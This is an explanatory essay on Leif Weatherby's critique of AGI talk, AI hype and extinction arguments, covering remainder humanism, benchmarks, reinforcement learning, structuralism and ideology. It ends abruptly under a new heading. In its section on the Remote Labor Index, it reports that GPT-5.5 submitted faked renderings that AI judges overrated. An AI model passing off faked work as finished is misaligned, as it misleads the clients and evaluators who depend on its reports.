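# Leif Weatherby's critique of AI hype, AGI talk and existential-risk arguments

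## Who is Leif Weatherby, and what does he think the AI debate gets wrong?

Leif Weatherby is a professor of German at New York University and the founding director of its Digital Theory Lab. He is best known for *Language Machines* (University of Minnesota Press, June 2025), a book about artificial intelligence, and for essays objecting to how companies, critics and safety advocates talk about AI. His central complaint is that people on opposite sides of the debate all measure chatbots against the human mind, whether to praise, fear or dismiss them, and so pay little attention to the language that chatbots clearly do produce.

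These machines are large language models (LLMs). Developers train these neural networks on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and then train them further to answer questions, reason and act. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples.

Much of the argument, though, concerns machines that may come later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a machine that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Weatherby, in *Our Spreadsheet Overlords* (2025), describes it as "human-level" but machinic reasoning. Superintelligence would be a system far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace the expected leap from AGI to superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s and Vernor Vinge's 1993 writing on a coming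 "Singularity". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

Weatherby calls those who promote the coming of AGI "boosters" and those who warn that it may destroy humanity "doomers". He connects both to the rationalists, the internet movement around Eliezer Yudkowsky that produced much early writing on AI and extinction.

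### From German Romanticism to chatbots

Weatherby trained in comparative literature and literary theory, and his first book, *Transplanting the Metaphysical Organ* (2016), is about German Romantic thinkers of around 1800. In an interview for a Minneapolis programme, Write On! Radio's *Leif Weatherby* (2025), he recalled finding that these writers were already thinking about technology, well before it pervaded daily life. He is also working on a history of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things, and how it drew on German Idealism, the philosophy of Kant, Hegel and their circle. He explained the connection to Robin Manley in a 2025 interview for the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog. The cyberneticians wanted to combine symbols with learning, he said, and turned to Kant because many of them had a classical education. He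 said the later cognitive sciences suppressed those questions, which have kept coming back.

Weatherby became interested in language models in 2019. OpenAI had given its GPT-2 model an opening about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued it as a complete science news story, with descriptions of the animals and quotations from researchers. It also gave the unicorns four horns. Weatherby noticed the mistake but was struck by the form, and he remembers thinking, "This is a genre machine." A science news story is a complicated cultural object, and no earlier program he knew of had managed much more than a paragraph.

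The writings and talks that matter most here are these:

- April 2023: "ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine", in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*.
- November 2023: "OpenAI: Metaphysics in the C-Suite", also in *Jacobin*.
- January 2024: *The Silicon-Tongued Devil*, a third *Jacobin* essay, which takes up the politics of language and Chomsky's linguistics.
- 29 May 2025: *Our Spreadsheet Overlords*, in the online magazine The Ideas Letter.
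- June 2025: *Language Machines* (2025), subtitled *Cultural AI and the End of Remainder Humanism*.
- June 2025: the interview with Manley.
- June 2026: The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026), which he wrote with the literary scholar Tyler Shoemaker and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht.
- October 2026: a Princeton lecture, the Center for Digital Humanities' *How to Reason with Words* (2026).

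The last two show that a year and a half of better models has not changed his mind. In June 2026 he and his co-authors still wrote of a "purportedly" general intelligence, for which they said nobody has a measure. In the abstract of the October lecture, Weatherby considers the now common view that LLMs can reason. If they do, he says, their reason must come from words, with poetics and rhetoric playing the role people usually assign to deduction and induction.

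The book is hard to read. Weatherby calls it "a theory book, pure and simple", and Matthew Kirschenbaum, in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025), found it rich, dense and "frankly difficult". It has still found some readers outside literature departments. Farrell, a political scientist, called it a "staggeringly ambitious effort to revive cultural theory" in Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025). Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer, reviewed it for the agency's journal in *Language Machines* (2026) and asked whether it could help intelligence analysts treat generative AI as an object of analysis instead of trusting it to do the analysis.

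### Remainder humanism

Weatherby calls the shared mistake "remainder humanism". In the interview with Manley, he describes it as a way of painting oneself into a corner. Once somebody says that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly", the discussion becomes a contest, like the American folk tale in which the railway worker John Henry races a steam drill. When the machine improves at x, the defender of humanity has to find something else that only people do, or say that x was never really the point. The human becomes the remainder, whatever is left after subtracting what machines can do. *Computation and its Connotations*, a review on the philosophy blog Deontologistics, quotes the book's phrase for the result, "a moving yet allegedly bright line between human and machine".

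Weatherby thinks this habit had prevailed since the early days of AI criticism, particularly in work that followed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and that ChatGPT made it untenable. Scholars of language had staked more on the capacity for fluent, chatty language than on any other.

His two main examples among the critics are the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky. Bender, with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021. They meant that a language model stitches together word sequences based on how such sequences combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". According to *Reckoning with the Mindless Speech of AI*, from the podcast Robots for the Rest of Us, Bender has more recently said that the result is not real language because nobody in the process intends to communicate anything. Chomsky instead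 holds that language is a matter of inner cognition and that the words people exchange are secondary, so we learn nothing about language from a machine that produces words.

Weatherby rejects both views. He argues against Bender that a speaker's intention is not what makes something language. Kirschenbaum illustrates the point by swearing in his own review, then asking whether the reader was really busy working out his communicative intent. Weatherby also rejects the phrase "synthetic text", which AI's critics use for chatbot output. He says that all text is synthetic, and that philosophers have understood writing as the mark of artifice since Socrates (in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates attacks writing as a poison for the memory). He is blunter about Chomsky, saying that a theory that ends up "essentially saying that words aren't language" has lost touch with its evidence.

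Both replies rest on Weatherby's claim that LLMs produce "real language". He supports it by observing that neither readers nor software can reliably tell machine prose from human prose, and mentions that his university switched off its plagiarism checker almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. This argument against Bender is weaker than it looks, because if meaning depends on intent, someone could have meant one of two identical paragraphs and nobody the other, and no test of the text could show the difference. Weatherby therefore needs a theory in which meaning lies in the relations among words. He goes back to structuralism for that theory, and his case depends on it. Kirschenbaum points out that the case is also limited, since the book discusses language in general but takes its examples only from English and German.

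The accusation that Bender and Chomsky are retreating also seems slightly off. Weatherby says Bender "retreats" to speaker's intent now that machines are fluent, but the parrots paper came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Chomsky, by Weatherby's own account, has been saying the same thing since 1957, and in an early 2023 opinion piece he reused examples from *Syntactic Structures* unchanged. Both may be wrong about language, but neither has changed position. The "moving" line fits the popular habit of finding a new human speciality after each advance much better than it fits either linguist.

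Weatherby's disagreement with Bender is narrower than its tone suggests. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies, that it was a marketing term from the start, and that talk of thinking machines gets its persuasive force from science fiction. Weatherby says much the same about science fiction, but they disagree about whether the text LLMs produce is worth studying as language.

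### The other half of the charge

Weatherby also calls AI's boosters and doomers remainder humanists, whereas most academic critics of AI would criticize only the companies. Boosters and doomers "basically accept the premise that machines are better than humans at everything", he told Manley, and then ask what people should do with their "tiny patch of remaining earth". They concede in advance nearly all the abilities that other remainder humanists say machines cannot have. Weatherby adds that they are planning for the emergence of superintelligence, which he says is not occurring.

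Weatherby argues that both camps start by drawing a bright line between humans and machines, then dispute which capacities each side has. This keeps them from looking at language, which in his view belongs to neither side because people did not invent it individually and it works as a system that no single mind contains. With that line in place, everyone can also keep assuming that thinking and culture are separate, though Weatherby regards this as an open scientific question. Broadly, he proposes studying LLMs as cultural systems. The cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik takes a partly similar view and calls them a cultural technology.

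This is why he expected the book to annoy AI's critics as much as its promoters. He shares much of the critics' politics. He told Write On! Radio that his outlook comes fairly directly from the Frankfurt School's critique of capitalism, and that nearly everything he sees the technology used for is bad. But he doesn't dismiss chatbots as worthless. He also said that "something magical and crazy and insane and mysterious just happened" in the history of culture, and that scholars should find out what it was.

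He also doesn't think humans and machines are alike, and says in the interview with Manley that giving up remainder humanism "does not mean saying humans and machines are the same". LLMs need massive amounts of data where people seem to learn from relatively little, and he is fairly sure the two produce language in quite different ways. But he objects to framing every question around the differences between humans and machines. He denies that anybody has captured intelligence in a machine, and doubts that intelligence is a coherent idea.

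That is hard to do consistently, and Weatherby doesn't always manage it. In the radio interview of July 2025 he said that there is "a certain level at which it can't really operate". His examples were the great novel and mathematical problems beyond the generic kind, where he thought AI might at most help to support proofs. This is very close to the error he criticizes, and his forecast about mathematics proved wrong within about a year. *Reify This* also contrasts the associations that a chatbot supplies with the discipline of "true thinking". One could defend that contrast as being about good and bad habits of inquiry, which people can have with or without a chatbot, but "true thinking" still echoes "more truly", the phrase he used to define the error.

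### Is the grouping fair?

If Weatherby means that people who warn of extinction believe today's machines outdo humans at everything, he is wrong about most of them. The best-known recent statement of the warning is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, called the title self-explanatory when announcing a talk by Soares. The title is a conditional about AI that does not exist yet. Nisan Stiennon (2026), who used to work at OpenAI, also distinguishes current AI from future systems in *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*. Stiennon thinks the AI of January 2026 was already powerful enough to transform the economy and politics, but worries more that alignment methods will still be faulty when much stronger systems arrive.

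The gap between "now" and "later" has admittedly narrowed. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport describes several Anthropic employees saying that the kinds of AI they are building could kill billions of people within the next few years. Newport, himself a sceptic, replies that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence. A few commentators use the present tense. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) tells readers that humanity's destiny is already mostly outside its control.

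More generously, Weatherby could be read as describing the argument's starting premise rather than anyone's beliefs about current products, though this interpretation is the report's, not his. Writers on superintelligence do ask readers to suppose a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything, and then ask how people would survive it, which fits his description fairly well.

The defenders have a reply to this version too, though I have also constructed this one. Remainder humanism defines what a human being is, but the extinction argument is about power and doesn't need such a definition. Smith's essay opens with a bite from a pet rabbit and the thought that a tiger's bite would have been fatal. A tiger is worse than a person at almost everything. An AI system could likewise be dangerous without consciousness, intention, taste or anything else on the humanist's list, if it was good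 enough at the few things that matter in a conflict. Someone could believe that humans are special in many ways and still fear it. I think this reply is right, and that it makes "remainder humanist" a poor label for the doomers, though it may suit some of the critics.

The link to internet rationalism is also looser than it was. Clark reports in his AI newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. The signatories include senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Weatherby could answer that the laboratories absorbed rationalist ideas long ago, which is plausible for some of them. Although the signatures don't show where each person's worry came from, tracing the worry to one online movement no longer explains who holds it.

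Boosters and doomers also agree that present models are steps toward a general intelligence. Weatherby disagrees for an unusual reason. He told Write On! Radio that an LLM is "a completely different kind of thing", and that his point was not how far away AGI is. Many other sceptics think AGI is a long way off, or that the current firms won't be the ones to reach it.

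## Why does he reject "general intelligence" as a way to understand these systems?

Weatherby's main argument against AGI is that people keep mistaking good test results for intelligence. He calls this the "performance fallacy" and defines it in *Our Spreadsheet Overlords* as confusing "optimization for intelligence itself". Optimization here means improving a system's results on a measurable task as much as possible.

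In the essay, Weatherby responds to three American commentators. In March 2025 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, explained why he was "feeling the AGI". Ezra Klein, from the paper's opinion section, had published an interview titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The statistician Nate Silver wanted people to "come to grips with AI". Weatherby jokes that Roose's reasons seem to amount to living in San Francisco. He doesn't examine the three men's evidence, because he objects to how they and many others infer what a system is from what it can do.

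### The argument in steps

1. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in place of a definition. Someone puts questions to a hidden machine, and if they can't tell that it is a machine, they should concede that it is intelligent. Weatherby's gloss is that we never know that other people are intelligent. We assume it, without asking to see how their brains work.
2. Engineers turned this judgement into a pass mark, and then built many more tests with pass marks of their own. Companies now release each model with a table of benchmark scores. Weatherby's extreme case is the Loebner Prize, a competition that for 30 years rewarded the most convincing chatbot.
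3. Chess had obsessed AI researchers for decades when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Nobody decided that Deep Blue was intelligent. Chess, people said, is after all rigid and logical.
4. Go then looked like the game that would surely require intelligence. AlphaGo, a neural network program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 (the essay says 2015), and nobody thinks AlphaGo is intelligent either.
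5. Language felt different, because people define themselves by it. Aristotle called the human being the animal with *logos*, which means both reason and word. Socrates had complained that a written text cannot answer its reader, and now texts could.
6. Fluent conversation is still a performance, though, so it proves intelligence no better than chess did. In Weatherby's view people are looking at "an unimaginably large cultural document", a record of human beliefs, actions and communications.

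Turing's paper supports the first step. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and observed that we usually follow the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Weatherby also seems right that Turing meant something broader than a pass mark, since the imaginary exchanges in the paper include arithmetic, chess and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge.

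He is less accurate on the details, though neither of his two slips weakens the argument much. He says the Loebner Prize took from Turing the idea that a chatbot should fool people roughly two-thirds of the time. Turing predicted that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, which means it would fool people about 30% of the time. Weatherby also mentions a machine "needing" to enjoy strawberries and cream, but Turing doesn't require this. He lists it among the things sceptics say a machine could never do.

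### Is "87% intelligent" a coherent idea?

Weatherby's best example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87% on it. He asks whether that means o3 is 87% intelligent, and whether that idea is even coherent. He thinks such questions get no attention in "benchmark culture", because by the time anyone asks them, engineers and journalists have moved on to the next test.

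By 2026 the series had moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an agent learns an unfamiliar interactive environment. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 "easily tops" it. The item also reports that the model scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November. The index's name illustrates Weatherby's objection, since calling a model "65 intelligent" makes no more sense than calling it "87% intelligent".

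But people who use these scores don't always commit the fallacy. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, said when o3's result came out that passing his test was not the same as having AGI. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, uses the score of 65 as a purchasing guide. The model took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average, so O'Shei recommends it for jobs that can run overnight and advises developers to send easier work elsewhere. Using a benchmark this way doesn't require any view about minds. The fallacy is to add up the scores and declare that a general intelligence is near, which is more or less what Weatherby thinks Roose and Klein are doing.

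### More capable than the sceptics allow

Weatherby thinks two errors dominate the discussion of AI. One is the performance fallacy. The other is made by critics who dismiss AI as a con by technology oligarchs and so can't explain why it is powerful. He rejects the descriptions "stochastic parrots" and "fancy autocomplete" because he thinks the systems can do more, and can do more harm, than these phrases suggest. He also expects all office work to change, from that of secretaries to that of executives.

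Weatherby objects to AGI talk partly because of what it leaves unexamined. While commentators argue over when a machine mind will arrive, he says, companies and governments are already using AI for administration, and few people look at that closely. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, similarly argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use. It added that the usual tests are a poor guide to whether AI can fulfil promises such as curing cancer. It also noted how much the definition of AGI can change, since an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

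The institute goes further than Weatherby and writes of the "shallowness" of today's models. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Weatherby's objection doesn't depend on the models being shallow or AGI being distant, because it would apply even to a machine that passed every test.

The essay offers no measure of whether AGI talk distracts people, which is an empirical question. Studying AI's real uses also requires some attention to capabilities. For example, an official deciding whether a department should buy an AI agent needs to know what the agent can do.

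### What a score can still tell us

Weatherby shows that a score doesn't define intelligence, but performance may still be important. This is easiest to see in a test built from paid work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test in October 2025. 新智元's Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes the set-up. The index contains 240 real freelance projects from Upwork, worth more than $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges then compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

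The best agent managed 2.5% at launch. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%.

Fable 5's score of 16.1% counts finished work that somebody would pay for, so it is close to the right measure for a client, or for a freelancer who competes for the same jobs. It is a poor measure of intelligence. If it measured intelligence, the best AI would have become more than six times as intelligent in about eight months. The July score also depended on things that have little to do with the model. The testers added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections, and they allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while other models got $50.

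Weatherby could find some support in the same test. When the organisers tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked renderings, and someone could detect this only by opening the model file and inspecting the geometry. Work that only looks successful is a real danger of optimizing for a score, but the remedy is a better test, which the human judges provided.

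### From grocery orders to open problems

The essay's account of agents has aged worse. Weatherby describes the reasoning models of 2025 as a tweak that companies made once chatbots stopped seeming magical. In his account, the model generates several responses, prints its "thoughts" and chooses the best response. It could then "do fun things, like fill an Instacart order or book a vacation", and after another round of funding, excitement about AGI would return. This was a fair enough description of that year's product demonstrations.

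In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to December 2026. That is more than were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a full year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

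These results don't seem to come just from computers being good at searching for counterexamples, which would be a narrow skill like chess. Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems on which OpenAI published results in October, also about a fifth. They also note, as context for the success rate, that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model.

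The evidence on how original this work was is mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The model had used it on two problems that "could not be farther apart". This fits Weatherby's picture of a machine that draws on the record of human culture. But Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and added that mathematicians also rely on a few tricks that they apply again and again. Weatherby's essay endorses Alison Gopnik's view that LLMs are incapable of human-style creativity, but it is getting difficult to say what that view rules out, at least in mathematics.

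A score of 32 out of 100 doesn't make a machine intelligent any more than beating Kasparov did. But calling the systems cultural documents gave Weatherby and his readers little reason to expect any of this, and his guess about mathematics in July 2025 was far too low. The people who commit the performance fallacy may have been confused about intelligence, but they got closer to what happened by extrapolating from benchmarks.

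### Training on success

The cultural description may have misled him because developers build a reasoning model in at least two stages, and only the first fits the phrase "a record of human beliefs, actions, and communications" well.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) to raise log *p*(next token | the tokens before it) across the training text, so the model gets better by matching what people wrote.

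In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The model attempts a problem many times, and a checker, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a proof verifier, gives each attempt a reward *R*. In the simplest case, *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The developers then adjust the weights to raise the expected value of *R* over the model's attempts. This makes successful lines of reasoning more likely, even if nobody has written them down.

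This method was public when Weatherby wrote. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it made by training an ordinary pretrained model in this way. This second stage of training used no worked solutions written by people. The model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

AlphaGo is one of Weatherby's own examples. The version that beat Lee Sedol first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat that version 100 to 0. Even if neither program is intelligent, AlphaGo Zero was certainly not a record of how people play Go.

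Weatherby knows that training continues after the first stage. The essay mentions "a new round of training" for agents but doesn't say what it consists of. He told Manley that companies keep updating their models "on the back end", often in secret, and that aims such as safety fit poorly with the model's "mathematico-linguistic core". So he treats later training as an intrusion into something that is basically language. This may be right about a chatbot's manners, but later training probably accounts for much of what the model can do in mathematics and programming.

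The objection has limits, because reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that can already produce plausible attempts. Otherwise there would be no successes to reward. People also choose the problems and decide what counts as solving them, and Sauer's trick presumably reached OpenAI's model through his papers. "A record of culture" is an incomplete description of these systems, but it still covers a large part of them.

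### One faculty or many skills?

Weatherby has not answered this objection in print, but he could reply that reinforcement learning works best where somebody can check the result. A model might become superb at proofs, good at code and passable at floor plans because developers found a way to reward success at each, without having any single faculty that could be called "general intelligence". This reply would build on a claim in the essay: "There is no one ability that makes up intelligence."

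Several recent findings fit this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that outdoes people on advanced mathematics can still sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. Even Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder quoted by the commentator Anatol Wegner, has spoken of a "disconnect between eval performance and actual real-world performance". Enthusiasts now use the word "jagged" too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

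The reply works well against anyone who thinks a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis can do everything else. It gets weaker as the range of skills widens. The freelance projects cover 23 fields, and no answer key exists for most of them. It would count against the reply if training on some tasks turned out to bring large gains on unrelated ones that nobody trained for. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test something like this, but a model's top rank doesn't show how well it learns.

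People's abilities are jagged as well. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes a commentary in *Nature* which declares that AGI has already arrived. The commentary applies the standard we use for humans, which is breadth and depth across many domains, not perfection. Salvaggio disagrees and traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system behaves and operates, whatever it is made of. The commentary is a hard case for Weatherby because its reasoning is so close to his first step. If we only ever assume that other people are intelligent, from how they talk and act, he needs a reason not to assume the same of a machine that talks and acts as well as they do.

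He could say that we also know how the machine came to talk that way, which is a relevant difference. Or he could repeat his doubt that intelligence is a coherent idea. That second answer may be his most defensible position, and it would justify dropping the question altogether. But it doesn't support his statement in the essay that LLMs lack "any spark of intelligence", since nobody can know that a machine lacks something if the idea of it makes no sense.

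## What does he want people to look at instead?

Weatherby wants people to set aside the question of machine intelligence and study LLMs as a record of how words relate in a culture, as a way of seeing that culture's ideology, and as ordinary office equipment.

### Meaning from other words

Weatherby's view is based on structuralism, which comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. He held that a word gets its value from the other words in the language. In a well-known example from his lectures, *sheep* and the French *mouton* can refer to the same animal, but *sheep* has a narrower value because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both. Weatherby told Manley in 2025 that a word's value depends on its position among all the other words, and that it has "no positive content" of its own.

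Suppose someone counts how often three words in a collection of texts appear near "hospital", "court" and "fee".

| | hospital | court | fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| nurse | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| lawyer | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Each row gives the coordinates of an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. Calculating it means multiplying the matching counts, adding the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two arrows' lengths. With counts like these, the result lies between 0 and 1.

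- Doctor and nurse: (4×3 + 0×0 + 2×1) / (√20 × √10) ≈ 0.99
- Doctor and lawyer: (4×0 + 0×4 + 2×2) / (√20 × √20) = 0.20

The counts put "doctor" very close to "nurse" and connect it to "lawyer" only through fees, and someone could make them without ever having met a doctor. This illustrates Saussure's idea, but an LLM learns much longer lists of numbers, by predicting tokens rather than by counting, and adjusts them to the passage in which a word appears.

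Word2Vec, a program from 2013, is a closer relative. The reviewer at Deontologistics remembers thinking it was the clearest vindication of Saussure anyone had produced. If two such networks start from different random numbers and learn from the same texts, they tend to arrive at the same relations among words, even though the numbers for any single word mean nothing by themselves.

Weatherby concludes that LLMs have captured language but not intelligence. Developers compress a huge amount of text into a matrix of numbers, and users sample from it. He thinks the results read as language because language consists mostly of relations among signs. In a passage of the book that Farrell quotes at Crooked Timber, he answers the complaint that LLMs don't "understand" their output by saying that computers don't understand computation either, but they do it.

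### How far does structuralism get him?

The toy example also shows a difficulty. "Doctor" appears near "hospital" because doctors work in hospitals and people write about it. The person counting the words needed no contact with doctors, but relied on writers who had it. Weatherby doesn't deny that the world exists, but he says the system of signs comes first and reference grows out of it. LLMs can't settle which comes first, because they learn from text by people who could already refer to things. They do show that a machine can learn a great deal from the relations between words alone, which is perhaps enough for his purposes.

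Deontologistics makes a more technical complaint, that Weatherby neglects inference. Anyone who understands "west" can go from "Los Angeles is west of New York" to "New York is east of Los Angeles". Counting neighbouring words won't teach this, since "east" and "west" appear near almost the same words and would have a similarity score close to 1. The best reply is that inferences leave patterns in text too, and that an LLM tracks much richer patterns than a table of counts does. Weatherby's October 2026 lecture on reasoning with words may be an attempt to fill this gap.

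Linguists had their own reasons for moving on from structuralism. A commenter on Farrell's review at Crooked Timber, who had studied in Bologna when the semiotician Umberto Eco worked there, recalled that structuralists had tried to explain meaning without the speaker's mind, but found that understanding even very simple sentences required guessing what the speaker meant. Weatherby could answer that LLMs handle many such sentences well, so the text must contain much of what a reader needs to make that guess. But someone could equally say that the model has learned to represent what speakers want, which would make it harder to separate language cleanly from cognition.

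Kirschenbaum also notes that the book leaves out evidence from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. This evidence might help Weatherby, because some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems, so thought can survive without much language. But he needs evidence of language without thought, and his main example of that is still the LLM itself. Kirschenbaum also complains that the book considers a narrow range of languages. The same kind of network learns Chinese, Turkish and Finnish, so the method at least isn't tied to one language family, but what a model shows about the culture of English speakers may still be wrong for everyone else.

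### A cultural technology, with allies

Weatherby is one of several scholars who treat AI as culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, puts LLMs in a line with writing, print, libraries and internet search. A passage quoted in Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, describes the models as "allowing humans to take advantage of information other humans have accumulated".

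Farrell's main reservation about *Language Machines* is that it takes "a few swings" at Gopnik's work, which he considers foundational to his own. He thinks Gopnik's and Weatherby's views can coexist, though they seem to differ in emphasis. A library is useful because somebody knew something and wrote it down, whereas Weatherby holds that language generates first and informs second. Weatherby's best reply would be that the library picture explains how a chatbot retrieves a fact but not how it writes a plausible story about unicorns, though Farrell could answer that libraries contain many stories too.

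In March 2026 Weatherby and Tyler Shoemaker brought many of these people together at New York University for a conference on "cultural AI". Shalizi, a statistician, gave the talk that Ben Recht treated as central to the event. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argues that generative AI is mechanized tradition, because it retrieves and synthesizes information by formula, human culture is also pretty formulaic, and formulas are traditional. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Recht (2026) picked out one sentence as a summary of the conference: "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself." Recht adds that this is often a good thing, because it frees people to think about something else.

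Shalizi came to this through statistics, and later wrote in Three-Toed Sloth's *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) that he was "meditating on" Weatherby's suggestion that he is trying to revive structuralism.

The approach has since reached engineers' meetings. In July 2026 in Seoul, the International Conference on Machine Learning, the field's leading annual conference, held its first workshop on evaluating AI as a cultural technology. The organizers came from Princeton, the Alan Turing Institute, Google DeepMind and Cornell, according to *Princeton's Meredith Martin Co-Organized First-Ever ICML Workshop on Culture and AI* (2026), published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities.

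### Ideology by numbers

Weatherby made his claim about ideology in April 2023, in Jacobin's *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine*. The article opens with a condolence message that Vanderbilt University's office for equity, diversity and inclusion sent to the campus on 16 February about a shooting at Michigan State University. In it, the office urged everyone to "come together as a community" and promote "a culture of inclusivity". A footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. The office apologized the next day, after an outcry.

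Weatherby's point is that, apart from the footnote, the message was what such offices usually write. Ideology here means the assumptions that a culture takes for granted and repeats in its ordinary language. He says ChatGPT is the first thing to bring it to the surface "quantitatively". An LLM gives every possible next token a probability. After "come together as a", it would presumably rate "community" far above "household". Because stock phrases are probable, a model of which words are likely to come next is also a model of stock phrases.

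The 2025 book develops this into a spectrum. Deontologistics describes it as running from poetry, where writers look for unusual combinations of words, to ideology, where people use the combinations that come most easily. Weatherby calls groups of words that often appear together "semantic packages". In one, "vaxx" appears with "experts", "sheeple", "masking" and "research".

His best example is a chatbot's error. He asked it about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, the famous book by Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, and it answered well. Then he asked about a book by his colleague Matthew Handelman on Adorno's circle and mathematics. Its answers repeatedly described mathematics as "socially constructed", which isn't Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that far fewer people have written about this overlap, so the model drew on phrases from academic critics of mathematics and from far-right attacks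 on "cultural Marxism". He calls LLMs "forensic with respect to ideology" because errors like this show which ideas tend to go together.

Farrell likes the example but calls the account "necessarily somewhat speculative", which is fair, because Weatherby infers the source of the error from the error itself. Researchers can partly check such guesses. Shalizi's slides include an example from Roger Grosse and colleagues, who in 2023 estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answer. One was a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Nobody seems to have done this for the Handelman answer.

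It is harder to tell whose assumptions a chatbot's output reveals. Later training makes a chatbot polite, cautious and helpful, so the tone of the Vanderbilt message may owe as much to OpenAI as to American culture. Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar, emphasizes the companies more. In *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025), he links LLMs to platform power and the automation of "cultural hegemony", the Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for a ruling group's success in making its values seem like common sense.

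Weatherby made a further claim in January 2024, when the summary of his second essay on the subject said that ChatGPT's texts "reinforce the basic assumptions of our culture". This claim needs different evidence, because the texts could reveal those assumptions without reinforcing them. Somebody would have to study how the texts affect the people who read them.

Sean Barnes took the idea seriously in a March 2026 review for the CIA's journal, written in a personal capacity. He suggests that analysts collect a model's false statements as clues to how narratives fit together. He also objects that Weatherby paints "with a broad brush", because some of what an LLM produces is honest insight rather than ideological kitsch. Weatherby's best answer is that outputs lie on a spectrum. He is describing the model's default, and a good prompt or a hard problem can push it elsewhere. Without a way to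 tell in advance which outputs lie at which end, though, this answer only evades the objection.

### Readers still care who wrote it

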